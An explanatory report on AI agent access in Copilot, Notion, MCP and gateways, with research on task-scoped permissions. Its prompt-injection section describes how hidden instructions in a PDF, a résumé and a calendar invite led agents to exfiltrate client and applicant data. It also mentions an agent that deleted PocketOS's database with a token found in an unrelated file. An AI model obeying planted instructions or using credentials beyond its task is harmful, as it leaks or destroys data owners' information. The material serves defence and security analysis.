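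Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) found that Copilot accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. Concentric AI is a vendor and drew its sample from its own customers. The figure also includes records that users are supposed to see, such as payroll data Copilot accesses for a payroll manager, so it doesn't measure oversharing.

*2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025), published on Concentric AI's site in September 2025, reports that organisations have an average of 802,000 files at risk. But an earlier Concentric AI announcement attributes the same number to the company's 2022 report, which came out before Copilot did. Stone also repeats the company's estimate that 16% of business-critical data is overshared, a figure that Petri presents as 2025 research.

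Varonis, another security vendor, reported that 90% of the organisations it studied had sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot, according to CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*. This figure is more relevant, but a single exposed file might be enough to put an organisation in the 90%. It also measures what employees could find rather than what they found.

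There doesn't appear to be an independent measurement of oversharing with a published method. A useful one would take a random sample of files that Copilot could show an employee, ask the files' owners whether that employee should have access, and report how often they said no. The vendors' figures suggest that overshared files are common, but they don't measure how often Copilot reveals one to the wrong person.

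### Allowing with exceptions and denying with grants

Let E be the set of sites that administrators have hidden from Copilot. Copilot can then search U minus E, while a null-first agent under the overlap rule can search G ∩ U. Suppose Lena can open 400 of the company's 1,000 sites. She needs 30 of them for her work, and another 12 are open to her by mistake. Suppose also that the administrators do a good but imperfect job under both systems.

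| (invented figures) | Allow with exceptions | Deny with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the assistant can search at first | 400 | 0 |
| What the administrators do | Hide 9 of the 12 mistakes | Grant 28 of the 30 sites she needs |
| Sites it can search afterwards | 391 | 28 |
| What is still wrong | 3 sites it shouldn't use | 2 sites it can't use |
| Who is likely to notice | Perhaps nobody | Lena, if an answer looks incomplete |

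Copilot's default is much more convenient. Lena gets useful answers on the first day, including to questions that nobody anticipated during setup. The company also has only one set of permissions to maintain. If she moves to another department and loses access to the marketing sites, Copilot stops using them for her without anyone updating a second list. And because Copilot answers with her own access, it doesn't give her a colleague's broader access, as an agent with maker credentials can.

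That last advantage weakens when several people read the answer, as in BudgetBot's Slack channel. Microsoft says its Channel Agent, which answers questions in Teams channels, checks only the permissions of the person asking and warns that person of the risk.

Microsoft can also fairly reply that Copilot didn't create the mistake with Bonus Guidelines. With a null-first assistant, the document would still have been open to every employee, and the company might never have found out.

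The main objection is that Copilot treats every permission as deliberate. The HR manager wanted to save time in 2019 and could reasonably assume that nobody outside the pay review would ever find the site. Microsoft tells administrators to find overshared content, clean up unused sites and make sure every site has an owner. That is sensible advice, but forgotten sites are the hardest to find. Nobody would have thought to give a null-first assistant access to them.

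Users can't be expected to catch these mistakes. In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), many participants were unsure what data Copilot could access or how to manage it. Lena may not realise she wasn't supposed to see the bonuses.

For a general assistant, Copilot's default is defensible if the company first restricts the sites that are open to everyone without good reason. Pay, legal and redundancy files need restricted site access, because hiding them only from Copilot leaves them open to any employee who finds them another way. Restricted Content Discovery is better as a temporary measure while the owners check who should have access. For an agent with one narrow job, there is much less reason to start with access to 400 sites.

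## Connecting outside agents: page pickers, personal tokens and tool lists

Copilot and Notion's Custom Agents are part of the products whose data they use. Many other agents run elsewhere, such as a coding assistant on a developer's laptop or another company's customer-service product, and need a credential before Notion accepts their requests. A company can set up a connection, which reaches only the pages people choose for it. It can also let someone create a personal access token, which lets a program act as that person, or let people sign in to Notion's MCP server, which gives AI assistants a set of ready-made tools.

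Dana, from the earlier examples, can open 400 of her workspace's 1,000 pages. She wants an outside support agent to work with three pages of complaints, one of which has 40 subpages.

| Method | Whose access the agent uses | Pages within its reach | Who sets it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal connection | Its own | 43 | A workspace owner creates it, then people add pages |
| Public connection | Dana's, for the pages she picks | Up to 43 | Dana, when she signs in |
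| Personal access token | Dana's | 400 | Dana, if the workspace lets her |
| Notion's MCP server | Dana's | 400, plus other sources she has connected | Dana, if the workspace allows the assistant |

### Choosing pages for a connection

An internal connection works in a single workspace, and only a workspace owner can create one. Notion gives it its own bot user but no access to any pages. Until somebody adds a page, every request it sends to Notion's API (the interface for outside programs) returns an error. The connection's owner can add pages in Notion's Developer portal, or a member can open a page's menu and add the connection there.

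Public connections are for products with many customers, each of whom signs in separately. They use OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an application without giving it their password. Notion describes these steps:

1. The product sends Dana to a Notion screen that lists what the connection would like to do, such as read or update content.
2. Dana opens a page picker, searches for the three pages and ticks them.
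3. She clicks "Allow access", and Notion sends the product a temporary code.
4. The product exchanges the code for a token and includes the token in its later requests.

If the product never completes the last step, it gets no access to the pages Dana ticked. She can return to the picker later and change her selection. Some products also offer a template, which Notion copies into the workspace as a new page and shares with the connection. An agent that only keeps its own task list could work on that page without access to anything the company had already written.

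The picker shows only pages Dana has Full Access to. Notion is less strict with Custom Agents, and she can give one view access to any page she can view herself. Notion may be stricter with connections because a connection has the same rights on all its pages, so Notion can't give it view-only access to just one of them.

Early versions of the picker offered only top-level pages, according to Notion's *OAuth improvements*, so anyone who wanted to share one nested page through the picker had to share the top-level page and everything beneath it. Notion later added the search box.

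Notion's help pages don't make clear whether a Custom Agent's access to a page includes its subpages, but a connection's access does include them. Dana's three ticks therefore cover 43 pages. Notion's description of the picker uses the phrase "all available child pages", which may exclude the 15 subpages that colleagues have closed to her.

An internal connection also keeps its access to pages after the person who shared them has left the company. A Custom Agent stops when it has a resource that none of its editors can open, but Notion describes no such check for internal connections. Workspace owners therefore have to review these connections from time to time in the Developer portal, where every owner can see them.

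### Read, insert and update

Each connection also has capabilities, which limit what it can do on the pages it can reach. Three of Notion's capabilities cover content. "Read content" lets a connection retrieve existing pages. "Update content" lets it change existing pages but not create any. "Insert content" lets it create pages without changing existing ones or reading them in full. Others cover comments and whether the connection receives users' names and email addresses.

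A web form that files customer complaints needs only the insert capability. Someone who took over the form could fill the database with rubbish but couldn't read other customers' complaints.

A request must satisfy both the page list and the capabilities, but the capabilities apply to every page on the list. If Dana's support agent has to read two pages and edit the third, its connection needs both read and update, and it can then edit all 43 pages. A Custom Agent can have a different level of access on each page. To do the same with connections, the company would need one that can read the first two pages and another that can read and update the third, and someone would have to manage two tokens for one agent.

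Changing a connection's capabilities can also surprise the people who shared pages with it. Notion's *Integrations support granular capabilities*, which announced the split between reading, inserting and updating, says that new capabilities on an internal connection apply to all the pages it already has. A year after colleagues shared their pages with a read-only connection, its owner could tick "Update content" and let it edit all of those pages. Notion doesn't mention asking the people who shared them. With a public connection, each user has to sign in again before the change takes effect.

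Connections created before 15 December 2021 kept all their existing abilities under the same announcement. They automatically received all the content capabilities and access to users' email addresses. One that has only ever exported data may therefore still be able to edit pages, unless somebody has since reduced its capabilities.

### Why an ungranted page seems not to exist

In *How can I give a Notion Integration full workspace access?*, a thread on the forum of the automation company Latenode, a developer searched a workspace with "lots of pages" and got an empty list. The search found pages only after the developer added the connection to each parent page.

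Missing links are harder to spot. A Notion database can have a relation, a column that links each row to pages elsewhere. Notion's *Frequently asked questions* advises developers who find this column empty to check whether they have shared the related content with the connection. If each complaint links to the customer's contract and nobody has shared the contracts, the support agent sees complaints from customers who appear to have no contract.

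Hiding ungranted pages stops a program from finding out which pages exist. Michev suspected that SharePoint returned "not found" errors for this reason. If a service returned "forbidden" for real pages and "not found" for invented ones, a program could identify the real pages by trying different addresses. Notion's Admin API avoids this by returning the same "not found" response to a request about someone in another organisation as it does to an invalid request.

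An agent with page-by-page access can't distinguish a page that doesn't exist from one that nobody has shared with it. If the company's refund policy hasn't been shared, the agent may tell a customer that there isn't one. If it has the insert capability, it may also write a duplicate policy. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent say that it found nothing among the pages it can access.

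People who replied to the developer on Latenode's forum said that Notion had no switch for granting access to the whole workspace. They called this a security measure and "a real headache for developers". They recommended a script that searches for every page and adds the connection to each one. As they describe it, the script would have the developer's original problem, because the search returns only pages the connection can already access. Selecting the top-level pages is easier, because the pages beneath them inherit access. In a workspace with 20 top-level pages, 20 selections would cover nearly everything.

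In this thread, the developer wanted access to the whole workspace after a search came back empty, which shows how a small inconvenience can lead to a broad grant of access. One thread can't show how many developers feel this way.

### Personal access tokens

A personal access token has no page picker. According to Notion's *Personal access tokens*, it can access whatever its creator can, and loses access to a page when the creator does. With Dana's token, the support agent could access all 400 of her pages, including those she can only view, which the picker wouldn't have let her share with a connection.

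Notion intends personal tokens for one person's scripts and for trusted tools that should act as that person. For team work, it recommends an internal connection. But its quick-start guide for developers begins with a personal token, because this avoids setting up a connection or an OAuth sign-in. Notion promises a first result in under two minutes.

In that guide, Notion asks the developer to create one private page. A personal token makes sense here because a private page must belong to someone. The exercise doesn't require reading any existing pages, but Dana's token could read 400 of them. Following the guide, she then stores the token in an environment variable, which programs started from the same terminal can normally read. Notion points out that this is safer than putting the token in the code. But a coding agent started from that terminal could probably read it too, and the agent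 that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

By default, Business and Enterprise plans restrict who can create personal tokens. Workspace owners can always create them, and on the Enterprise plan administrators can also allow selected groups to do so. On cheaper plans, an ordinary member may find broad access easier to get than narrow access, because they may be able to create a token that reaches every page they can open, while only a workspace owner can create an internal connection.

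Personal tokens expire, which is an advantage over page grants. The creator can choose a period from 7 days to a year, and Notion defaults to a year. Administrators can list every token in the workspace and revoke any of them, but they can't read the tokens themselves. If they change the policy so that Dana can no longer create tokens, her existing ones stop working too. If she needs a script for only a week, a seven-day token that reaches 400 pages may be less dangerous than a connection that reaches 43 pages and is forgotten for years.

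It isn't clear whether Dana could make her token read-only. Notion's reference page on capabilities covers personal tokens as well as connections, but the guide to personal tokens describes only two capabilities, one for the API and one for Workers, a separate Notion feature for developers.

### What a tool list permits

An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. An agent connects to the server through a program called the client. In many clients, the customer can choose which tools to enable and which ones need a person's approval. Unlike Notion's page picker, these settings don't limit which pages the agent can reach.

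Workato's *Notion Pages MCP server* has a tool called update_page, described as "Updates metadata and properties for an existing Notion page." Dana might enable it so that the support agent can mark complaints as resolved. This approves the action, but neither the tool's name nor its description limits which pages the agent may update. The agent specifies a page each time it calls the tool, so it would use the same tool to change a complaint or a payroll record.

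Whether the change succeeds depends on which credential the server uses. If the server uses the token of an internal connection that has access to Dana's three pages, the agent can update those pages and their subpages. If it uses Dana's personal token, the agent can update any page she can edit. Her tool list would look the same in both cases.

A single tool name may cover both harmless and harmful actions. Gomez examined a Microsoft MCP server for managing Copilot Studio agents and found that listing and deleting shared one tool name. A customer who enabled that tool so an agent could list things would also have let the agent delete them. The server advertised nine tools before he signed in and fourteen afterwards, so anyone who reviewed the list before signing in would have missed some.

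Approval prompts can cover part of this gap. By default, Notion's Custom Agents ask before using any outside tool that isn't read-only, so a person who sees that the agent is about to change a payroll page can refuse. But Notion says that servers label their own tools as "read-only" or "destructive", and that it hasn't verified the labels on custom servers, which a workspace adds by entering a web address. If the prompts rely on these labels, as seems likely, a tool that deletes records could run without approval because its developer wrongly labelled it read-only.

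Even a correctly labelled read-only tool can disclose information. If the support agent searches an outside service for "Acme late refund lawsuit", whoever runs the service learns about the lawsuit. Notion therefore recommends giving an agent with outside tools access to as few pages as possible.

### Scopes in the MCP specification

MCP has its own rules for limiting a client's access. The 28 July version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow its OAuth-based rules if they support authorisation. Clients that start a server as a program on the same computer should instead get credentials from that computer's environment.

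When a web server follows the rules, a client's access can grow as the agent needs more:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should specify the scopes the client needs, such as files:read.
2. The user authorises the request, and the client receives a token.
3. The agent later tries to change a file. The server should refuse with the error "insufficient_scope" and specify files:write.
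4. The client requests a new token, the user authorises it, and the client tries again.

This is similar to null-first permissions, because the agent gets write access only when it first needs it. But when the client requests the new token, it combines the scopes it requested before with the ones it now needs, so that it doesn't lose access halfway through a job. The specification doesn't require the scopes to be reduced afterwards, so an agent that edits one file on Monday may still be able to edit files on Tuesday, when it only has to read them.

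A carelessly configured server can also lead clients to request too much. Under the specification, if the server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a developer could easily mistake it for a full catalogue.

The scopes in the specification's examples cover a kind of action on files in general, not on particular files. Servers may work out the required scopes from the details of a request, so a developer could build one that needs a separate scope for each page, but the specification doesn't require this. It does require the client to include its authorisation in every web request and the server to reject tokens that weren't issued for it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version also has clients check which authorisation server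 sent a response. This makes signing in safer but doesn't narrow the scopes.

When an agent works at night, nobody is there to authorise a wider token. The specification lets a client acting on its own behalf either try to get a wider token or abandon the request.

### How Notion's own MCP server sets access

If Dana connects an AI assistant to Notion's MCP server, the assistant can access the content she can access, according to Notion's *Security best practices*. There is no page picker, so this includes all 400 pages. If she has connected sources outside Notion, the server can also return whole Slack threads, Google Drive files and emails, but only those that her own connection to each source can access.

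Notion's *Build MCP client* explains that each tool checks its access limits when the client calls it. The client's token works only with Notion's MCP server and currently lasts about eight hours. The client can renew it for up to 180 days, after which Dana has to authorise the connection again. The guide mentions connections that belong to the workspace and act as a bot, but doesn't describe how they get access to pages.

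SecureAuth, which sells identity software, says that Notion's server has no granular scopes and that users choose which pages to share when they sign in. The first claim fits Notion's guide, which lists scopes for details such as the user's email address but none for pages. The second contradicts Notion, which is the better authority on its own server. SecureAuth may have been thinking of the picker for public connections. An administrator who relied on its description might expect the assistant to have access to three pages and their subpages when it actually had access to 400 pages.

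Companies could limit Notion's older MCP server, which they run themselves, to chosen pages, because it uses the same API as connections and can run with an internal connection's token. However, Notion's *Get started with MCP* calls this server a last resort and says Notion no longer actively maintains it. Notion therefore steers outside assistants towards a server that gives them access to everything the user can open, even though it made page-by-page access the basis of its own Custom Agents.

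Notion workspace owners can manage the clients people have connected, but they need the Enterprise plan to limit which ones people may connect. Notion advises users to turn on confirmation before any action that changes content. This setting is in the client, so the advice helps only if the client offers it and the user leaves it on.

### Where a limit is enforced

Some companies put a gateway between their clients and an MCP server. With Speakeasy's gateway, an administrator can allow or deny each of Notion's tools for particular teams and roles. SecureAuth's gateway starts with a rule that allows every call, the opposite of default-deny, and administrators add denials above it. With that setup, if Notion added a tool for deleting pages, agents could use it until an administrator wrote a rule against it. A gateway also can't stop calls that bypass it. Dana could connect her assistant directly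 to Notion's MCP server unless the workspace prevented her.

The server is a safer place for a limit, because every client has to go through it. For example, the MCP server from Agility CMS, which makes software for managing website content, requires confirmation before anyone publishes, unpublishes or deletes content, whichever client they use.

In November 2026, Gomez discovered that the separate tool lists of his three Copilot Studio agents gave little protection. The sales, finance and inventory agents were part of a conference demo in which a fourth agent passed them work. All three used one MCP server with eight tools, and Gomez gave four to the sales agent and two each to the others, with no overlap. Copilot Studio enforced these lists in software, so the finance agent couldn't call the inventory tool even in response to a prompt injection.

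Gomez then looked in the server's code for the check that would refuse an inventory request from the finance agent, and found none. The server required no key or token and answered every request that reached it. Copilot Studio's connector had no credential to send either. Gomez had also made the server available through an anonymous tunnel, which gave the program on his own machine a temporary public address. While the tunnel was open, anyone with the address could use all eight tools.

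This was hard to tell from the agents' settings, which specified that each call ran under the signed-in user's connection, even though that connection carried nothing to identify the user. Gomez also found that the fourth agent passed the whole conversation to whichever specialist it called. If the fourth agent had already collected stock figures from the inventory agent, the finance agent could presumably read them in the conversation without calling the inventory tool.

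Gomez doesn't consider this a defect in Copilot Studio, and blames himself for mistaking a tool list for an access control. Some servers don't need to identify their callers. Microsoft's *Five Minutes to Your First MCP Connector in Copilot Studio* connects an agent without authentication to DeepWiki, which answers questions about public code. Following the same steps with a server that holds customers' credit records is dangerous.

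He suggests asking who enforces a tool permission when the caller isn't the agent. Notion's connections do well on this test. Someone who stole the internal connection's token could send requests from any program, but Notion would still limit them to the 43 pages and the actions the connection's capabilities allow. A thief with Dana's personal token could reach all 400 pages until the token expired or somebody revoked it.

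Gomez considered using Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which connects agents to a database, for his demo. Its seven standard tools are more general than his eight. One of them, read_records, can read every table the company has made available, so a tool list could no longer separate credit records from inventory. But administrators can also set rules for each role, down to single fields, and the server applies them to every tool. Gomez hadn't yet rebuilt the demo this way. If he did, and the server also checked who was calling, it would refuse a finance user's request for inventory records whether the request came from the agent or a script.

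## Hidden instructions in files the agent reads

An attacker who gets an agent to read a file they wrote may be able to use the agent's access without stealing a token. In September 2025, within a day of Notion releasing version 3.0 with its new AI agents, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity published a test of this kind of prompt injection on Notion's personal agent, which acts as the user.

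### A PDF that leaked a client list

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a test in which CodeIntegrity made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid a false work instruction in it. The instruction was in white text on a white background, so a person wouldn't notice it but the model could read it. When a user uploaded the PDF and asked for a summary, the agent also opened the company's client list and sent the clients' names and annual revenue figures to an outside server.

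The agent leaked the client data through Notion's search tool, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, as Willison explains in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. The agent put the data into a web address, and whoever ran the site at that address could read it in the site's records. This was a demonstration, and neither account mentions a real theft.

The access checks worked correctly throughout, because the user was allowed to open the client list.

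### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. It also reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written.
3. It can send information somewhere the attacker can see.

If any one of these is missing, this kind of theft fails, but an attacker might still get the agent to delete or change something.

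The second condition matters because a model receives everything as one sequence of text. As Willison explains, it can't reliably tell its user's request from a sentence in a file. In *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier called this the fundamental problem in the Notion case and wrote that no agent system was then secure against such attacks.

Dana's complaints agent has to read private pages to do its job, and customers wrote much of the text on those pages. It therefore meets the first two conditions, and only the third is optional.

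### An edit that took effect before the user answered

Notion responded to CodeIntegrity's report on 22 September. It told The Decoder that it had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attachments, and that users now had to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators could also set a central policy on links or turn off agents' web access.

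Three months later, PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, found a way around the approval step. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks Notion's assistant to update the notes in a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the résumé leads the assistant to insert an image into the tracker whose web address contains the tracker's contents. Notion asks the user whether they trust the outside site, but refusing doesn't prevent the leak, because Notion has already saved the edit and the user's browser has already sent the contents to the attacker by requesting the image. The data leaked in the test included salary expectations and feedback on candidates.

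PromptArmor reported the fault on 24 December through HackerOne, a service that receives security reports for other companies. HackerOne's staff reviewed the report before it reached Notion, and it was closed as "not applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and deployed a fix that night. PromptArmor also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail could leak data through images, but the fix PromptArmor describes covers only edits to documents.

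### What page grants would have changed

Neither test used a null-first agent. Suppose CodeIntegrity's PDF reaches Dana, who can open 400 pages, including the client list. Suppose also that the hidden instruction works and the agent can open any web address.

| What the agent can read | What an attacker could obtain | Can it summarise the PDF? | Can it compare the PDF with the client list? |
|---|---|---|---|
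| Everything Dana can open | Anything on 400 pages | Yes | Yes |
| The PDF and the client list | The client list | Yes | Yes |
| The PDF only | The PDF, which the attacker wrote, and anything Dana types in the chat | Yes | No |

Limiting the agent to the client list protects the other 399 pages, but CodeIntegrity's instruction was written to obtain the list itself. The user in the test wanted only a summary of the PDF, so an agent with access to nothing but the PDF could have done the whole job without leaking any of the 400 pages.

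In PromptArmor's case, an agent with access only to the hiring tracker would have leaked just as much, because the attacker wanted the same page that the user wanted the assistant to update. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task requires. This keeps a misdirected agent away from unrelated data, but it can't protect the data the task requires.

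A company could give one Custom Agent access to the résumé and another access to the tracker, but the first agent's notes might pass the hidden instruction to the second. The survey counts messages from other agents as untrusted content for this reason. If a recruiter copied the notes into the tracker instead, the tracker would be safe, but the recruiter would be doing most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

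Old grants also increase the data that hidden instructions can expose. If Dana gives her agent the client list for one comparison in March and forgets to revoke access, instructions hidden in a PDF in June can lead the agent to read the list, even if that day's job is only a summary.

### Outgoing channels need their own grants

A list of pages shows what an agent can read but not where it can send that information. People control that separately with a Custom Agent's web switch, its list of Slack channels, and an option to confirm each email before the agent sends it. Dana's agent has to post a summary in one Slack channel and doesn't need the web. With web access off, a hidden instruction might still make it post something embarrassing in her team's channel, but outsiders who can't read it wouldn't learn anything.

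Some ways of sending data out are harder to recognise. In PromptArmor's test, the assistant only edited a page, and the user's browser contacted the attacker, so turning off web search would probably not have stopped the leak. PromptArmor asked Notion to require the user's approval before loading outside images in pages the AI creates or changes.

An agent with ordinary write access can leak data without making any web request. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports a flaw that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant. An attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the target later asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings in a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in many companies' configurations. Google has since fixed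 the flaw.

Edit access to a Notion page that guests can open carries a similar risk. Before Dana grants it, she should check both what is on the page and who can read it.

### Link approval and web limits

A Custom Agent pauses before it opens an address it generated. That pause would have given CodeIntegrity's user a chance to refuse, and the client names in the address would have been a clue that something was wrong. PromptArmor's test shows that the pause has to come before the action takes effect. The exact rule also matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher got around OpenAI's restriction on which links ChatGPT could open. OpenAI closed that gap in December 2025.

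Notion's *How Notion 3.0 protects against prompt injection risks* also tells users to be cautious with unfamiliar content, which is hard to do. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied instructions planted in the documentation that agents read for software projects, and none of their 15 participants detected them. With so few participants, the true detection rate could be as high as about 18%, but even then most attacks would go unnoticed. It may be easier to judge an approval prompt with a strange address in it, which the participants weren't doing.

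Turning off web access is more dependable because neither the user nor the model has to recognise an attack. It also keeps out hidden instructions on web pages. An agent that researches competitors needs web access, but Notion lets administrators restrict which addresses agents may open. The allowed addresses should not include any site where a stranger could collect what the agent sends.

### Marking and detecting outside material

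Keenan and Brackett write that Notion tags and monitors external data, and can stop an agent and ask a person to confirm if something looks suspicious. They don't explain what a tag does. Tags might trigger a confirmation request for every outgoing action once an agent has read outside material, which would help even if nobody recognised the attack. If tags only mark material for a detector to check, the protection depends on how well the detector recognises attacks.

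Tools for detecting hidden instructions have a poor record. According to PromptArmor, Notion uses a language model to scan uploaded files, and hidden text can cause the model to classify a file as safe. PromptArmor didn't try to defeat the scan, and points out that an attacker could put the instructions in a web page or a Notion page, neither of which Notion appears to scan. Kao and colleagues evaluated 18 defences, 12 rule-based and 6 using language models, and found that neither type reliably detected planted instructions without too many false alarms. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

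### Does a larger model help?

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that produce compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. This seems to support Notion's advice to use a larger model for untrusted content, though the models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the reason.

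A larger comparison found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually do worse.

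More recent figures come from the developers. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives OpenAI's results for hidden instructions in material that agents process.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (published by Anthropic) | Average attack success (published by OpenAI) |
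|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The columns measure different things, so only the order of the models is comparable. Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, resisted attacks best of the three in Anthropic's figures and worst in OpenAI's. A company therefore can't assume that a developer's most capable model is its safest.

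Opus 5 shows that resistance to prompt injection can improve a great deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own tests of browser agents. But prompt injection is still unsolved, as Keenan and Brackett say, because single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate applied to real files, an attacker who sent one PDF to agents at 1,000 companies could expect about two leaks.

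The model that reads a file may also not be the one Dana expects. Notion recommends its Auto setting, which lets Notion choose a model for each request. It also suggests faster, lighter models for agents that do one focused part of a larger job. This conflicts with Notion's own security advice if that part is opening customers' attachments. Dana should choose the model herself for any agent that reads files from outside the company, based on injection tests rather than model size.

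## Experiments that fit permissions to each task

Dana chooses which pages her agent can access before she knows everything she will ask it to do. Her grants have to cover every job the agent might receive, so most of them are unnecessary for any one job. Unused access is common in ordinary software too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions.

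Several research groups want software to set an agent's permissions separately for each task. An issuer, a program outside the agent, reads the user's request, gives the agent a small set of permissions and withdraws them when the task ends. People still set limits on what the issuer can grant.

### One task under both kinds of grant

Suppose Dana's agent has several jobs that together need 25 pages (ignoring subpages for now): three pages of complaints, the client list, the refund policy and 20 customer contracts. On Monday she asks for the weekly summary, which needs only the complaint pages.

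Halfway through, the agent finds a complaint that blames a service outage and links to the engineers' report. Nobody foresaw that the agent would need the report, and it isn't among the 25 pages.

| (invented figures) | Fixed grant | Task-based grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the agent can read at the start | 25 | 3 |
| When it reaches the link | It can't open the report | It can't open the report, so the issuer asks Dana |
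| If Dana allows access | 26 pages | 4 pages |
| After the task | 26 pages until somebody removes one | None |

If Dana is asleep, the agent writes the summary without the report under either system.

The fixed grant works better if the complaint links to one of the contracts, because the agent can already read it. The issuer has to interrupt Dana or decide for itself whether to allow access. As in the GitLab example, letting the issuer decide is risky because a stranger wrote the text that led to the request. An attacker could use a complaint to request the client list in the same way.

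### Role ceilings, a task classifier and forbidden combinations

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, proposed an issuer that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The role ceiling is a fixed maximum for each department.
- The task classifier is a model that reads the task's description and predicts which permissions it requires.
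- The forbidden combinations are rules, based on company policy, that remove a permission if the agent would hold it together with another that makes it dangerous.

One rule stops an agent that can read a database from sending web requests, which it could use to leak the data. The Data and Analytics department is exempt because its analysts need to do both.

The workshop paper supplied data for testing this design but didn't test it. Noyan used a language model to create 600 tasks for a fictional company with six departments, and labelled each with the fewest permissions it required, out of 15 kinds. The tasks were generated and labelled in separate steps to avoid circularity. A human review of 60 tasks agreed almost perfectly with the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect). However, that figure was calculated after disagreements were adjudicated, so the initial labels probably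 matched less well.

Noyan also revised the company's policy and the tasks together, which cut the number of tasks that needed access beyond their department's ceiling from 46 to 3. A real company could find mistakes in its role permissions this way even without a classifier.

### How much access the classifier removed

In September 2026, Noyan published an evaluation of the full design. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received instructions and six examples, and with a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

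| Share of the 100 test tasks | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Lacked a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |

Haiku granted more access, so it broke fewer tasks but left more agents with access they didn't need. Noyan preferred RoBERTa for security and Haiku where finishing tasks matters more.

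To measure the access removed, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with all 15 permissions holds 31 points. The next table shows results for RoBERTa with stricter thresholds for riskier permissions.

| Checks applied | Weighted access removed | Tasks that lacked a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
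| All three checks | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the classifier to the role ceiling tripled the access removed but raised broken tasks from 2 to 23 in 100. The 84.4% figure overstates the method's success because removing necessary permissions also counts as a success, so an agent with no permissions at all would score 100%.

With the classifier alone, the average task kept 4.89 of the 31 points, and only 0.53 of those were unnecessary. So the classifier was good at limiting access but much worse at making sure the agent could complete its task.

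Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary, averaged over the 15 kinds. No setting of either model met both conditions. A hypothetical version with a fixed list of approved cases for sending email outside the company reduced the share of tasks lacking a necessary permission to 18%. The remaining mistaken denials were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar fix would remove most of them.

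A company could run the system in a mode that only records what it would have denied. This wouldn't break any tasks and could reveal agents that request odd permissions, but it wouldn't limit the agents' access.

### Why the forbidden combinations did nothing

RoBERTa never granted a forbidden pair of permissions, so the third check had nothing to remove. Noyan then simulated an attacker bypassing the classifier, so that only the role ceilings and the ban on forbidden combinations still limited access. These rules reduced three departments' weighted access by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

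Nearly all these tasks were harmless. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair that blocked them. For example, an analyst's task might require web requests but no uploaded files. The department's ceiling includes both, so the rule removes web requests and the task fails. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works and blocking it only when it tries to use the second permission in a pair, but hasn't tested this.

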